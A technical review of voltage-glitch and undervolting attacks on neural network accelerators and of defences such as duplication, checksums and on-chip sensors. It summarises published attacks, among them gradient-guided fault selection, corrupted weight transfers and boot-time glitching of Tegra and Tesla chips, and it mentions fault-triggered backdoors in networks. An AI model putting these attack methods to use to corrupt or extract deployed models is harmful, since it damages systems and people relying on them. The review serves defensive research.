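# Defences against voltage faults in neural network accelerators: redundancy, error-tolerant training and on-chip sensors

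## How a voltage drop corrupts a neural network accelerator

A neural network accelerator is hardware that runs neural networks quickly, mainly by doing many multiplications and additions in parallel. Like any digital chip, it needs a steady supply voltage. When the voltage drops too far, some circuits become too slow to finish within a clock cycle, and some memory cells lose the bit they hold. The chip may crash, or it may keep running and produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

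An attacker can cause this deliberately. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes voltage glitching as the use of brief, controlled disturbances in a device's power supply, a technique with an established record against cryptographic hardware. Undervolting, or running a chip steadily below its rated voltage, can cause the same errors but is also used legitimately to save energy. Switching power grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that power. Much of what engineers know about accelerators at low voltage therefore comes from work on saving energy rather than on attacks.

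### The parts of an accelerator

A trained network consists largely of stored numbers called weights. To process an image or a sentence, the accelerator multiplies weights by input values and adds up the products, layer after layer. The values passed from one layer to the next are called activations.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator of a common type, designed for robots and simulated rather than manufactured. Its core consists of grids of 128 × 128 identical units. Each unit holds a weight and has a multiplier for 8-bit numbers and a 24-bit accumulator, which keeps a running sum. Inputs move across the grid from left to right, partial sums travel down the columns, and finished sums leave at the bottom. The clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds (ns). On-chip memory around the grids holds up to 71 MB of weights and activations, and a link connects the chip to separate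 memory chips for data that does not fit.

Control logic directs where data go and when. *DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, uses an open-source accelerator for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture). The accelerator runs a stream of instructions, some of which load weights from off-chip memory into an on-chip buffer.

### The timing condition

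Small storage cells called flip-flops take in a new bit at every edge of the clock. Between one row of flip-flops and the next lies the logic that multiplies and adds. A signal leaves the sending row at one clock edge and has to reach the receiving row, and settle, before the next edge. Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, write the condition as:

clock period ≥ clock-to-output delay + logic delay + setup time + skew

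The clock-to-output delay is the time a flip-flop takes to output its new value, and the logic delay is the time the signal takes along the slowest path. The setup time is how long the value must be stable at the receiving flip-flop before the clock edge. Skew is the difference between the clock's arrival times at the two flip-flops. Boutros and colleagues add skew as a worst case, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks, give it a sign and subtract it; the difference is only one of convention. If the right-hand side exceeds the clock period, the receiving flip-flop may store a wrong value, which is called a timing fault.

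Lower voltage lengthens the logic delay. A logic gate changes its output by charging or discharging a small capacitance, and the transistor that does so passes less current as the supply voltage approaches the transistor's threshold, the voltage at which it begins to conduct. Liu and colleagues give the textbook formula for a simple gate:

delay = C / (k(V − T)) × [2T / (V − T) + ln(3 − 4T / V)]

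Here V is the supply voltage, T is the threshold voltage, C is the capacitance, and k depends on the transistor's dimensions and material properties. Because V − T is squared in the denominator, the delay rises by a larger percentage than the voltage falls. With a supply of 0.9 V and, for illustration, a threshold of 0.3 V, a 5% drop in voltage lengthens the delay by about 11%, and a 10% drop lengthens it by about 24%. Modern transistors follow the formula only roughly, but their delay also rises as the voltage falls.

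Suppose the clock period is 2.0 ns and the slowest path, with all four terms counted, takes 1.75 ns. A 10% slowdown stretches the path to 1.925 ns, and every bit still arrives in time, but a 15% slowdown stretches it to 2.0125 ns, and the signal misses the clock edge. Any slowdown below about 14.3% is harmless, which is why chip makers leave such a margin. Several experiments have measured its width.

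At a given clock frequency, the point of first failure is the highest voltage at which computation errors appear. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) found a range of voltages below this point in which the chip still ran but the network lost accuracy, and below that range the system crashed. Most defences target the silent errors that occur while the chip is still running.

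In an adder, the carry moves from the lowest bit towards the highest, as in addition on paper, so the high-order bits tend to arrive last. Xie and colleagues analysed the timing of their multiply-and-add units in circuit simulation and found that these bits fail more often. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers never exceeds 16,384 in size, whereas the top bit of a 24-bit accumulator is worth 8,388,608, so one late bit can cause an error much larger than the correct sum. The error may not repeat, because a flip-flop that samples a signal while it is changing can hover between 0 and 1 and then settle on either value. Liu and colleagues describe this condition as metastability.

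### Where the drop comes from

Voltage reaches the circuits through the power distribution network: a regulator on the board, the wiring of board, package and chip, and capacitors along the way that hold charge in reserve. Boutros and colleagues express the drop between the regulator and any point on the chip as:

voltage drop = current × impedance of the power distribution network

Impedance extends resistance to varying currents, and its size depends on how fast the current varies. A steady current I causes only a resistive voltage drop, I × R, where R is the resistance of the wiring. A sudden change in current adds a drop of L × dI/dt, where L is the inductance of the wiring and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. For example, a steady 20 amperes through 1 milliohm causes a drop of 20 millivolts. A jump of 5 amperes within a nanosecond, through 10 picohenries, adds 50 millivolts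 while the jump lasts.

Capacitors soften the jump by supplying current for a short time. They help less at points further away, so the voltage can vary across the chip, and a sensor in one corner may give a poor reading of the voltage in another. Boutros and colleagues warn that ordinary power-saving, which stops and restarts the clock of idle circuits, can also disturb the voltage, so a detected drop doesn't necessarily mean an attack.

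### Faults in arithmetic, in memory and in transfer

*AFarePart* (2025), a study of how to divide networks among accelerators, names buffers and multiply-and-add logic as parts that voltage glitches often affect. The distinction matters for defence mainly because errors in buffers and errors in logic last for different lengths of time.

A timing fault in the arithmetic corrupts the sums in progress. Once the voltage recovers, the next sum is correct, but an incorrect activation may already have passed into later layers.

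A bit flipped in memory stays flipped until the cell is rewritten. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) report that the bit error rate, the probability that any one stored bit is wrong, rises exponentially as the voltage drops below the lowest error-free level. Small manufacturing variations make some cells weaker than others, in a pattern that usually differs from chip to chip, and a cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at lower ones too. Their standard error model gives every bit position the same chance of flipping, whereas timing errors in an adder are more likely in the bits that depend on late carries.

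The effect of a bit flip depends on the bit's position. In signed 8-bit form, the weight 3 is 00000011. If the lowest bit flips, the result is 00000010, or 2, a change that most networks can tolerate. If the highest bit flips, the result is 10000011, or −125, because the highest bit counts as −128. The accelerator keeps using the wrong weight until something overwrites it in memory.

Error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with each word of memory, are the usual remedy. Xie and colleagues assume that these codes deal with memory faults and leave those faults out of their experiments. Stutz and colleagues object that common codes cannot correct several errors in one word, and that at a bit error rate of 1% the chance of two or more errors in a 64-bit word is 13.5%. Both can be right, because at a rate of 0.01% the same calculation gives only about one such word in 50,000. The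 codes suffice near the voltage at which errors first appear but fail at lower voltages, and an attacker may be able to choose how far the voltage drops.

A voltage drop can also corrupt weights as they are loaded onto the chip. *Deep-Dup*, by Rakin, Luo and colleagues, introduced an attack of this kind in 2021. Luo and colleagues explain that a brief disturbance during the transfer from off-chip memory leaves wrong data in the on-chip buffer, where the error persists like a memory fault. An error-correcting code computed only on arrival would protect the wrong value. Boutros and colleagues point out that the attack would not work against accelerators that keep their weights permanently on chip. This requires a network small enough to fit entirely into on-chip memory, such as the one that controls the robot's movements in the design of Xie and colleagues.

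A voltage drop can also disrupt the control logic, making the hardware skip an instruction or crash. Tests of defences often omit these control faults. For instance, Xie and colleagues inject errors only into the results of matrix multiplications and convolutions (the sliding-window sums common in image networks), so their tests do not cover a controller that fetches the wrong data.

### Routes of attack

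On a shared FPGA, several customers' circuits run at once in separate regions, and a fixed portion called the shell manages memory and network connections for all of them. The regions share a power supply, so a customer whose circuit draws a large and abruptly changing current can lower the voltage in a neighbour's region without physical access to the machine. Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA*, noted that public cloud providers did not then offer such sharing, for security reasons. Experiments on this kind of attack therefore concern researchers' prototypes of a service that customers could not yet rent.

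Attackers may also be able to cause faults through software that controls voltage and frequency. Processors adjust both to the workload. Murdock, Van Bulck and colleagues explain in *Plundervolt* that a processor works correctly at each frequency only within a certain range of voltages. Software with enough privileges may be able to request a combination outside that range. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers used this method to cause random faults on graphics processors and make an image-recognition network misclassify its inputs. Some vendors have since disabled the software interface, which prevents the attack without a detector.

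An attacker with physical access to the device can disturb its power supply directly, using equipment that Liu and colleagues estimate costs 50 to 600 dollars. Because the supply feeds the whole chip, the attacker can't easily confine the fault to one computation. Prolonged underpowering is easy but imprecise, while a short, well-timed glitch is more selective but requires knowledge of the chip and the program it runs. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that clock and voltage glitches caused misclassifications on devices running neural networks.

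*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cautions that fault rates from FPGA experiments do not apply directly to packaged accelerator chips, because the available ways of causing faults differ between the two.

### Defences and how to judge them

Redundancy repeats or cross-checks a computation and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Error-tolerant training exposes a network to simulated hardware errors while it learns, so that it stays accurate when real ones occur. On-chip sensors measure the supply voltage, or its effect on circuit speed, and raise an alarm when faults become likely. Feng, Ye and colleagues, in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, divide earlier work on FPGAs into methods that duplicate the network and methods that make it more robust.

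Coverage is the share of faults of a stated kind that a defence detects or corrects. A defence may catch nearly every isolated bit flip and still miss a voltage drop that corrupts two redundant copies in the same way, which is called a common-mode failure. This is a practical risk because logic, multipliers, buffers and routing share a single supply line on the FPGA that Salami and colleagues studied, an arrangement they note is typical of modern FPGAs.

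For sensors, *NonSense* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a disturbance, raising an alarm and completing the protective response. Detection coverage can overstate the protection if the response comes too late. The voltage regulator in Xie and colleagues' design takes 90 ns for a 50 mV change, or 45 clock periods during which the arithmetic may be wrong.

The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free runs that a detector flags as faulty. Even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. A rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms in a million runs. If ten of those runs are faulty and the detector catches all ten, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

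Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly while faults occur. Stutz and colleagues instead measure the test error with bit errors present. They separate random errors from adversarial ones, in which the attacker chooses a limited number of bits to do the most damage. Adversarial errors can be much more harmful. Luo and colleagues note that faults in randomly selected weights may reduce accuracy only trivially, while Deep-Dup could ruin a network by disturbing tens of weight transfers out of millions. An accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported with the error rate or the limit on how many faults the attacker can cause.

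Defences take up chip area, time and energy, though not always at the same stage. Duplication repeats the computation on every run. Checksum tests, which compare sums that must agree, add little overhead when nothing goes wrong, but Xie and colleagues observe that recovery often means recomputing the result, which may take too long for a robot that has to react. They consider retraining effective for smaller image networks but too computationally demanding for the language models in their robots. Their own circuit, which sets impossibly large sums to zero, adds 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power in simulation. *DeepShuffle*, which varies the order of weight transfers, adds about 3% to inference time.

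## Attack experiments on real hardware

The effects of published attacks on working accelerators range from no measurable loss of accuracy to misclassification of almost every input. Most of this variation comes from how much timing slack the clock leaves, whether the attacker chooses which values to corrupt, and whether those values are temporary sums or stored weights. Several attacks on commercial devices take over the chip while it starts up, without targeting the neural network.

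### Clock margin

The most reassuring result comes from Boutros and colleagues, who gave an attacker and a victim separate regions of an Intel Stratix 10, a large data-centre FPGA. The victim ran MobileNet-V1, a compact image classifier, on an accelerator that the design software rated as safe up to 540 MHz. At that frequency, even their strongest attack left accuracy at 71.7% over 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

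Part of the protection came from the timing margin. To measure it, the team first filled the victim's region with 1,600 short chains of logic, each with a circuit that records whether the signal arrived in time. With the attacker switched off, the chains failed only above their rated clock frequencies. The design software had added an average of 13% of the longest path's delay to the clock period, with a range of 5% to 21%. If a whole path slows down like the simple gate in the earlier delay formula, with the same illustrative voltages, the average margin covers a voltage drop of about 6%, the smallest about 2.4% and the largest about 9%.

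The attack used up the margin in some chains, which then failed at clock frequencies that were safe according to the software. Separating the two designs on the chip made faults harder to cause but did not prevent them. Faults appeared when about three quarters of the attacker's circuits were active, compared with about half when the designs were intermixed. The card was new, and Boutros and colleagues expect the margin to shrink as its transistors age.

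The network's tolerance for errors provided the rest of the protection. With no attack, the clock could run 27% to 31% above 540 MHz before accuracy fell, which is more than the timing margin alone would allow. At around 700 MHz, the output scores differed from the correct ones, but accuracy was unchanged. A redundancy check that duplicates the computation might well report errors in that range, even though they make no difference to the user.

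Under the strongest attack, 18% headroom remained, which puts the clock limit near 637 MHz. Above 650 MHz (680 MHz under a weaker attack), the accelerator could not finish the 50,000 images because paths in its control logic missed the clock edge. Perfect protection of the arithmetic would therefore have raised this design's clock limit by only about 13 MHz.

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) reduced a neural network's accuracy on a shared FPGA. They attacked LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, on a PYNQ-Z1 development board. After 4,500 brief glitches during the second convolutional layer, accuracy fell by up to 14% from a fault-free 96.17%. The attacker had no details of the network and used a delay sensor to identify which layer was running from changes in voltage. The same number of glitches at random moments reduced accuracy less.

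Luo and colleagues attribute the damage partly to how FPGA designers often run the multiplier blocks at twice the clock frequency of the surrounding logic. This raises throughput but halves the time available for each step. In a separate test of such blocks, nearly every computation came out wrong at the highest attack strength, even though the design software had reported no timing violation.

In the same test, a block sometimes repeated its previous result because the new one was not ready, and sometimes delivered a value with no visible pattern. Luo and colleagues use these two kinds of error to explain why the first fully connected layer, which ran longest, lost less accuracy than the second convolutional layer under the same number of glitches. In a fully connected layer, they argue, a product that arrives one cycle late can still enter the running sum. Convolutions involve more multiplications,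 so they may produce more of the unpredictable errors. The argument is plausible but indirect, since they observed the two kinds of error in isolated blocks and not in the running network.

A repeated result is also hard to recognise as an error, because its value is within the normal range. The circuit of Xie and colleagues removes only impossibly large sums, so it would miss this error.

The two FPGA experiments differ in board, chip, number format and network as well as in clocking, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from the clock. Both experiments used attack circuits designed to pass the automatic checks that cloud providers apply to customers' designs, so those checks cannot replace a defence in the accelerator.

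A timing margin helps only as long as the attacker cannot change the clock. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked three consumer Nvidia graphics cards through the software that sets their voltage and clock frequency. They assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a cloud provider's virtual machines, and through it the graphics driver, but who cannot read the victim's memory. Even when the voltage and frequency are each within their permitted range, they can cause faults if the voltage is too low for the frequency.

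This rules out a separate lower limit on the voltage as a simple remedy. Qiu and colleagues propose that the hardware accept only matched pairs of voltage and frequency. A check in the driver would not be enough, because their attacker controls the driver. They tested on desktop and laptop computers, not data-centre cards, and used software containers in place of a cloud provider's virtual machines.

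### Random and chosen faults

Which values an attacker corrupts can matter far more than how many. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, for networks that researchers tested with both random and deliberately chosen faults. The Lightning figures come from one of the three cards, a GeForce GTX 1650. The last row comes from Deep-Dup, the attack on weight transfers.

| Experiment | Network and data | Accuracy without faults | Loss, random faults | Loss, chosen faults |
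|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 78.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues | AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 72.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | ResNet-18, small photographs | 97.6% | 3.5 | 66.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 72.7 |
| Rakin and colleagues | VGG-11, small photographs | 90.2% | 0.2 | 79.3 |

The VGG-11 comparison is clearer because it used more random faults (100) than chosen ones (77), so the number of faults cannot explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues limited chosen faults to about ten per inference, but their table of random faults doesn't give a matching count. Across all three cards, chosen faults reduced accuracy by an average of 64.5 percentage points; the average is 69.1% in the later journal version of the work.

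The gap follows from how a network reaches its answer. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to any value in the network gives the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes. For a small error,

change in loss ≈ gradient × error in the value

If the gradient is 0.001, an error of 2 raises the loss by 0.002, which will hardly ever change the answer. If the gradient is 0.5, the same error raises the loss by 1, which may well change the answer. A random fault will usually hit a value with a small gradient, but an attacker who knows the gradients can target values with large ones. The formula is only approximate for errors as large as a flipped high-order bit, but it is good enough to rank the candidates.

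Qiu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot access the victim's weights, but their search for faults uses the trained network's gradients, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the network, which is easy to get if the model is publicly available. The attacker does not need to see the inputs. Faults chosen in advance for all inputs caused an average drop of 61.3 points, compared with 67.7 for faults tailored to each input.

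Deep-Dup also works without a copy of the victim's network. In this setting, which Rakin and colleagues call black-box, the attacker has some sample images, sees the network's output scores, and knows when weights are passing between memory and chip. The attacker tries faults on the victim's accelerator and keeps those that do the most harm. This takes thousands of runs, so a service that limits queries, or returns only the winning class without its score, would make the search slower or harder.

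Attackers can also aim for a particular wrong answer. In 67.9% of attempts, Qiu and colleagues made LeNet-5 on the GTX 1650 classify a digit as another digit of their choice. They put the success rate of the best adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, at about 98%. They attribute the difference to the fact that an attacker using adversarial examples can adjust every pixel over many rounds, whereas glitches are imprecise and have to succeed within a single inference. The attack also did worse on real hardware than in their simulations, because the real faults did not always occur at the intended time and place.

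Making faults less reliable does not stop such an attack. In Deep-Dup, 84.84% or 58.91% of glitches corrupted the intended transfer, depending on the circuit used. Rakin and colleagues then varied this rate. At 80%, an attacker needed an average of 23.8 attempts, including failed glitches, to make a small network, ResNet-20, misclassify nearly all images of one class. At 40%, the attacker needed 39.

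These results show that a network that keeps its accuracy through 100 random faults may still fail after 77 chosen ones, as VGG-11 did. Random faults are a reasonable model for a chip run at reduced voltage to save energy, and for an attacker who can only disturb the power supply crudely. Tests with random faults greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can time glitches precisely.

### Sums, weights and where the weights are kept

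The results differ most sharply for two versions of MobileNet. Boutros and colleagues found that MobileNet-V1 lost no accuracy at its rated clock frequency, while Rakin and colleagues found that MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 70.79% to 0.19% after a single corrupted transfer.

Voltage faults can corrupt weights or individual multiplications. In Deep-Dup, a voltage drop delays one packet of weights on its way to the chip, and the receiving side stores that packet twice and loses the next one. Every later computation that should use the lost weights is wrong. In a convolutional layer that produces a map of 112 × 112 values, one weight contributes to as many as 12,544 sums per image, whereas a timing fault in one multiplication affects only one of those sums.

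One caveat to the MobileNetV2 result is that it comes from the white-box experiments, in which the attacker knows the whole network and plans the attack on an offline copy. The black-box results, which Rakin and colleagues describe as actual measurements from their FPGA, are less extreme but still severe. On ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, 26 attacked transfers made the network misclassify every ostrich image, while its overall accuracy fell from 72.97% to 46.96%. On YOLOv2, a network that locates objects in photographs, 30 transfers cut the standard detection score from 0.428 to 0.06.

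The accelerator that Boutros and colleagues tested keeps all its weights on the chip, where Deep-Dup cannot reach them. For networks too large for that, Rakin and colleagues tried keeping only the most sensitive layers on the chip. In ResNet-20, 80% of the weights that their search selected were in the first two layers and the last one. With those three layers protected, the attacker switched to weights in the remaining layers but had to target 29 transfers instead of 14. For VGG-11, the number rose from 63 to 141.

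Larger networks also resisted the attack better, though the gain was modest for the added capacity. Quadrupling the capacity of ResNet-20 raised the number of attacked transfers required from 14 to 21, and doing the same to VGG-11 raised it from 63 to 84. The attacker also needs to know when a particular weight is being transferred, which DeepShuffle aims to hide.

Keeping weights on the chip does not protect the arithmetic. In Lightning, targeted faults in the values the network was computing did about as much harm as Deep-Dup's corrupted weights. When faults land at random, a weight fault does more damage than a fault in a computed value, because each weight is reused so often. But an attacker who can choose the target needs only a few wrong sums to do similar harm, and a defence that checks only memory will miss them.

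### Taking over the chip at start-up

Researchers with physical access to commercial AI hardware have also glitched it. Their best-documented successes are attacks on the boot process, in which a chip loads its software and checks the manufacturer's digital signature on it. These attacks do not require a neural network to be running.

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked the Nvidia Tegra X2, an embedded chip with a processor and graphics unit. They say it is used in Tesla's driving computers and Mercedes infotainment systems. A voltage glitch on the processor that handles start-up re-enabled a hidden bootloader that Nvidia used for testing and had disabled in shipped chips. The bootloader let the team run its own code with the highest privileges and extract the start-up software and decryption keys. Once tuned, the attack took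 less than ten seconds, and usually less than two.

The effect does not have to be permanent to be useful to an attacker. Bittner and colleagues point out that a small implant on the circuit board could repeat the glitch each time the device starts. Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips. The company said newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

A similar attack worked on Tesla's driver-assistance computer. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues targeted the security processor of Autopilot hardware 4, which dates from 2023. They succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on a single chip, or about one in 206. At their rate of about 33 attempts per second, that is a success roughly every six seconds. The attack was mostly the same as on the previous generation, and they found no improved protection in the newer hardware.

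*Back in the Driver's Seat*, a talk at an event held by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, also describes using voltage glitching to take control of Autopilot. The stated motive is access to camera recordings and other sensor data that could help investigate crashes.

The consequences for the neural network are indirect but serious. Tesla encrypts the network's weights, and the decrypted weights never leave the neural processor's secure memory, but Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key that encrypts them among the secrets an attacker can extract. Two deeper keys of the chip seem to be safe. An attacker who had the weights, which Lightning and the white-box version of Deep-Dup require, could search offline for damaging faults or misleading inputs.

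Defences that protect the arithmetic do not stop this kind of attack. An attacker who controls the software from start-up can load different weights, and duplicated computations will then produce the same wrong answer. Checksums will pass because the accelerator multiplied the attacker's weights correctly. Error-tolerant training does not help either, since the hardware is making no errors by then.

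Protection has to begin before the network loads. Bittner and colleagues recommend combining voltage monitors, which could shut the chip down when they detect a glitch, with start-up software that checks important decisions more than once. They expect neither to give complete protection, because a monitor may miss some shapes of glitch and no existing fault model covers every fault a processor can suffer. For devices already in use, Nvidia suggested physical barriers such as resistant epoxy and metal shielding. These make an attack harder, but an attacker interested in a single device could move the chip to their own circuit board.

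### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks have a wider range of goals. *BarkBeetle* (2025) aims to steal a model by applying real voltage glitches to a microcontroller during inference. The model is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, and a successful glitch sends the program down a branch it would not have taken. The practical attack needed more effort than the ideal version, which the paper attributes to the randomness and limited precision of voltage glitching. It predicts that electromagnetic pulses or lasers will narrow that gap.

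The experiment does not involve a neural network accelerator, but it shows that accuracy under attack, a common way to judge defences, is the wrong measure when the attacker wants to learn the model. A defence could keep average accuracy high and still let through the few wrong answers that reveal how the model works. Withholding the answer whenever a check fails would give the attacker less information, although the refusal itself may reveal some.

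For packaged accelerators, much of the evidence comes from methods other than voltage glitching. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* uses single electromagnetic pulses on a commercial accelerator. It also describes earlier work by Breier and colleagues, who used a laser to disturb a neural network on a microcontroller and later showed that flipping the signs of numbers can help to recover a trained network's parameters. A defence designed only for drops on the main supply may not work against these attacks. For instance, moving the voltage regulator onto the chip would make the supply harder to reach, but Bittner and colleagues note that electromagnetic pulses need no contact with the supply.

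*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) considers faults as the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in a network that stays dormant until a particular signal activates it. Such a network could behave normally in ordinary tests, and random fault tests would probably miss the backdoor too unless one of the faults happened to match the trigger.

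## What duplication and checksums guarantee in theory

Duplication, or double modular redundancy (DMR), computes a result twice and compares the answers, while triplication, or triple modular redundancy (TMR), computes it three times and takes the majority. The copies can run side by side on separate circuits, which takes more chip area, or one after another on the same circuit, which takes more time. Duplication needs about twice the area or time of a single computation, and triplication needs about three times as much.

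When two copies disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which one is right. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) describes processor clusters for spacecraft in which a pair of cores therefore blocks its output after a mismatch. A group of three cores can vote and then restore the faulty core from the state of the other two.

In *SNIFF*, a paper on recovering a network's parameters by flipping signs, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) compared redundancy with other protections against faults that make a processor skip an instruction. They state that N copies can withstand up to N − 1 faults, because the attacker has to hit the same instruction in every copy. One alternative replaces arithmetic with look-up tables of specially encoded numbers. It detects every skipped instruction unless two in a row are skipped, but a multiplication takes seven clock cycles instead of four, each operation needs a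 65 kB table, and the method works only for fixed-point numbers. A hardware sensor adds about 1.1% to the area. In earlier tests, such sensors detected 97% of laser faults and all electromagnetic ones, but these figures do not cover voltage glitches. For critical applications, Breier and colleagues recommend combining several protections.

The N − 1 figure depends on each copy needing its own fault. Breier and colleagues say that defeating parallel copies normally takes several injection devices. This is true of a laser aimed at one spot. But they also describe voltage glitching as a global method, and one glitch on a shared supply can reach every copy.

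### The chance of an undetected error

Suppose that each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, and that two wrong answers are identical with probability q. If two copies fail independently, then

chance of an undetected error = p × p × q = p²q

With p and q both at 0.001, this is one run in a billion. About one run in 500 raises an alarm, because either copy may be wrong.

With three copies, any of three pairs could produce the same wrong answer, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 3p²q. Triplication is therefore slightly worse than duplication at preventing silent errors, but it keeps working when one copy fails. Only about three runs in a million end without a majority.

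These formulas do not hold when one cause affects both copies. Mitra and McCluskey, in *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?*, list power-supply disturbances among the causes of common-mode failures. Let c be the probability that a voltage drop hits both copies during a run, and s the probability that they then produce the same wrong answer. The formula becomes

chance of an undetected error ≈ c × s + p²q

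If a shared drop occurs in one run out of 10,000 and causes identical errors in a tenth of those cases, the first term is one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the second term, so making the individual copies more reliable would hardly help. An attacker who can cause the drop at will brings c close to 1, so the protection depends almost entirely on s.

The value of s depends on how the fault changes the output. In the *DeepStrike* experiments, a multiplier block sometimes repeated its previous result. Two identical copies working in step on the same data could both repeat the same number, so comparing them would not reveal the error. If the blocks instead settled on unpredictable values, the copies would rarely match.

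Corrupted weights are harder for duplication to catch. If a glitch damages weights on their way to the chip, as in Deep-Dup, every copy that reads them from the same buffer will compute the same wrong answer. Duplication helps only if each copy loads its own weights.

### Keeping the copies from failing together

Giving each copy its own power supply removes the most direct common cause of faults. *DM-RSA-OAEP* (2026) describes a scheme for RSA, a widely used encryption method, that runs two related computations on two chips and accepts the result only if the checks agree. The paper proves that if both computations instead share one chip's power and clock, two faults in the checking steps are enough to make the device accept a wrong result every time. It calls the scheme's guarantee "architectural, not algorithmic". The proof does not cover neural networks, but duplicated inference depends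 on separate hardware for the same reason.

If an FPGA powers all its logic from a single supply line, giving each copy its own supply requires a second chip. Even then, the two regulators may draw on the same source upstream, and an attacker with physical access can glitch both. *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* (2020) found that the number of phases and the capacitor size of an on-chip regulator influence how well a cryptographic circuit resists voltage glitches. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) lists the minimum physical separation between copies among the details that remain unpublished.

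Another remedy is to run the copies at different times. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement for processors, called lockstep, in which two cores execute the same instructions a short delay apart. A single disturbance then hits the cores at different points in the program, so the errors differ and the comparison can detect them. This works well against accidents, but an attacker who knows the delay can glitch twice, timing the second glitch to hit the second core at the same point in the program as the first.

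Breier and colleagues suggest randomising the execution times. Suppose the second run starts in one of 100 random time slots, and the attacker has already corrupted the first run. One short glitch will hit the matching moment of the second run in one attempt out of 100. The other 99 attempts should end in a mismatch, so the device has to respond to repeated alarms, for example by shutting down. If it only tries again, the attacker can keep going until a glitch succeeds. Random timing also does little against steady undervolting, because the voltage is low whenever the second run starts, and the same slow path may fail again on the same data.

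The copies can also use different circuits for the same function. Mitra and McCluskey simulated this for eight small logic circuits. They fixed one wire at 0 or 1, then searched for the second fault that would escape detection most often. With identical copies, the worst choice was the same fault in both, and the comparison detected none of the wrong outputs. With different designs, it detected 30% to 70% of them on average, depending on the circuit. For faults that lasted a single clock cycle, the output was either correct or flagged in 88% to 93% of cases. Pairs with different designs took between 4% less and 7% more area than identical pairs.

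Those percentages don't apply to voltage drops. A stuck wire is a local fault, whereas a voltage drop slows every path at once, and two designs that use the same kind of multiplier may have the same slowest step.

### The checksum test

A checksum test (algorithm-based fault tolerance, or ABFT) also computes a value in two ways, but it compares only sums. Huang and Abraham introduced it for matrices in 1984.

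Take a layer with n inputs x₁ … xₙ and m outputs y₁ … yₘ. Each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights:

yⱼ = x₁W₁ⱼ + x₂W₂ⱼ + … + xₙWₙⱼ

Adding up all the outputs and grouping the terms by input gives

y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ

where rᵢ is the sum of the weights in row i. The left side uses the finished outputs. The right side needs only the inputs and the row sums, so it predicts the total without computing any individual output.

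Let x = (1, 2), and let W have the rows (3, 1) and (0, 4). The outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, which add up to 12. The row sums are 4 and 4, so the prediction is 1 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, and the test passes. If a bit flip turns the 9 into 25, the outputs add up to 28 instead of 12, and the test detects the error.

Suppose the fault hits a weight instead. Flipping the highest bit of the 8-bit weight 4 turns it into −124. The outputs become 3 and −247, which add up to −244. Row sums computed beforehand from the clean weights still give a prediction of 12, so the mismatch reveals the error. But if the accelerator recomputes the row sums from the corrupted weights, the second sum becomes −124, the prediction becomes 4 − 248 = −244, and the check misses the error.

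The weight sums should therefore be computed from a trusted copy of the network before the weights are sent to the chip. This is also convenient, because the weights do not change during use. *Shavette* (Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) computes the sums in advance for each network to save time.

Convolutions allow the same test because they are linear. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *FT-CNN*, derive it from the identity

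D ⊗ W₁ + D ⊗ W₂ = D ⊗ (W₁ + W₂)

where D is the input, W₁ and W₂ are two filters (the small sets of weights that slide across the input), and ⊗ stands for convolution. Convolving the input with the sum of the filters gives the same result as convolving it with each filter and adding up the outputs. For example, sliding the filters (1, 1) and (2, 0) along the input (1, 2, 3) gives (3, 5) and (2, 4), which add up to (5, 9). The summed filter is (3, 1), and sliding it along the same input also gives (5, 9). If the layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, the test has to include the sum of the biases.

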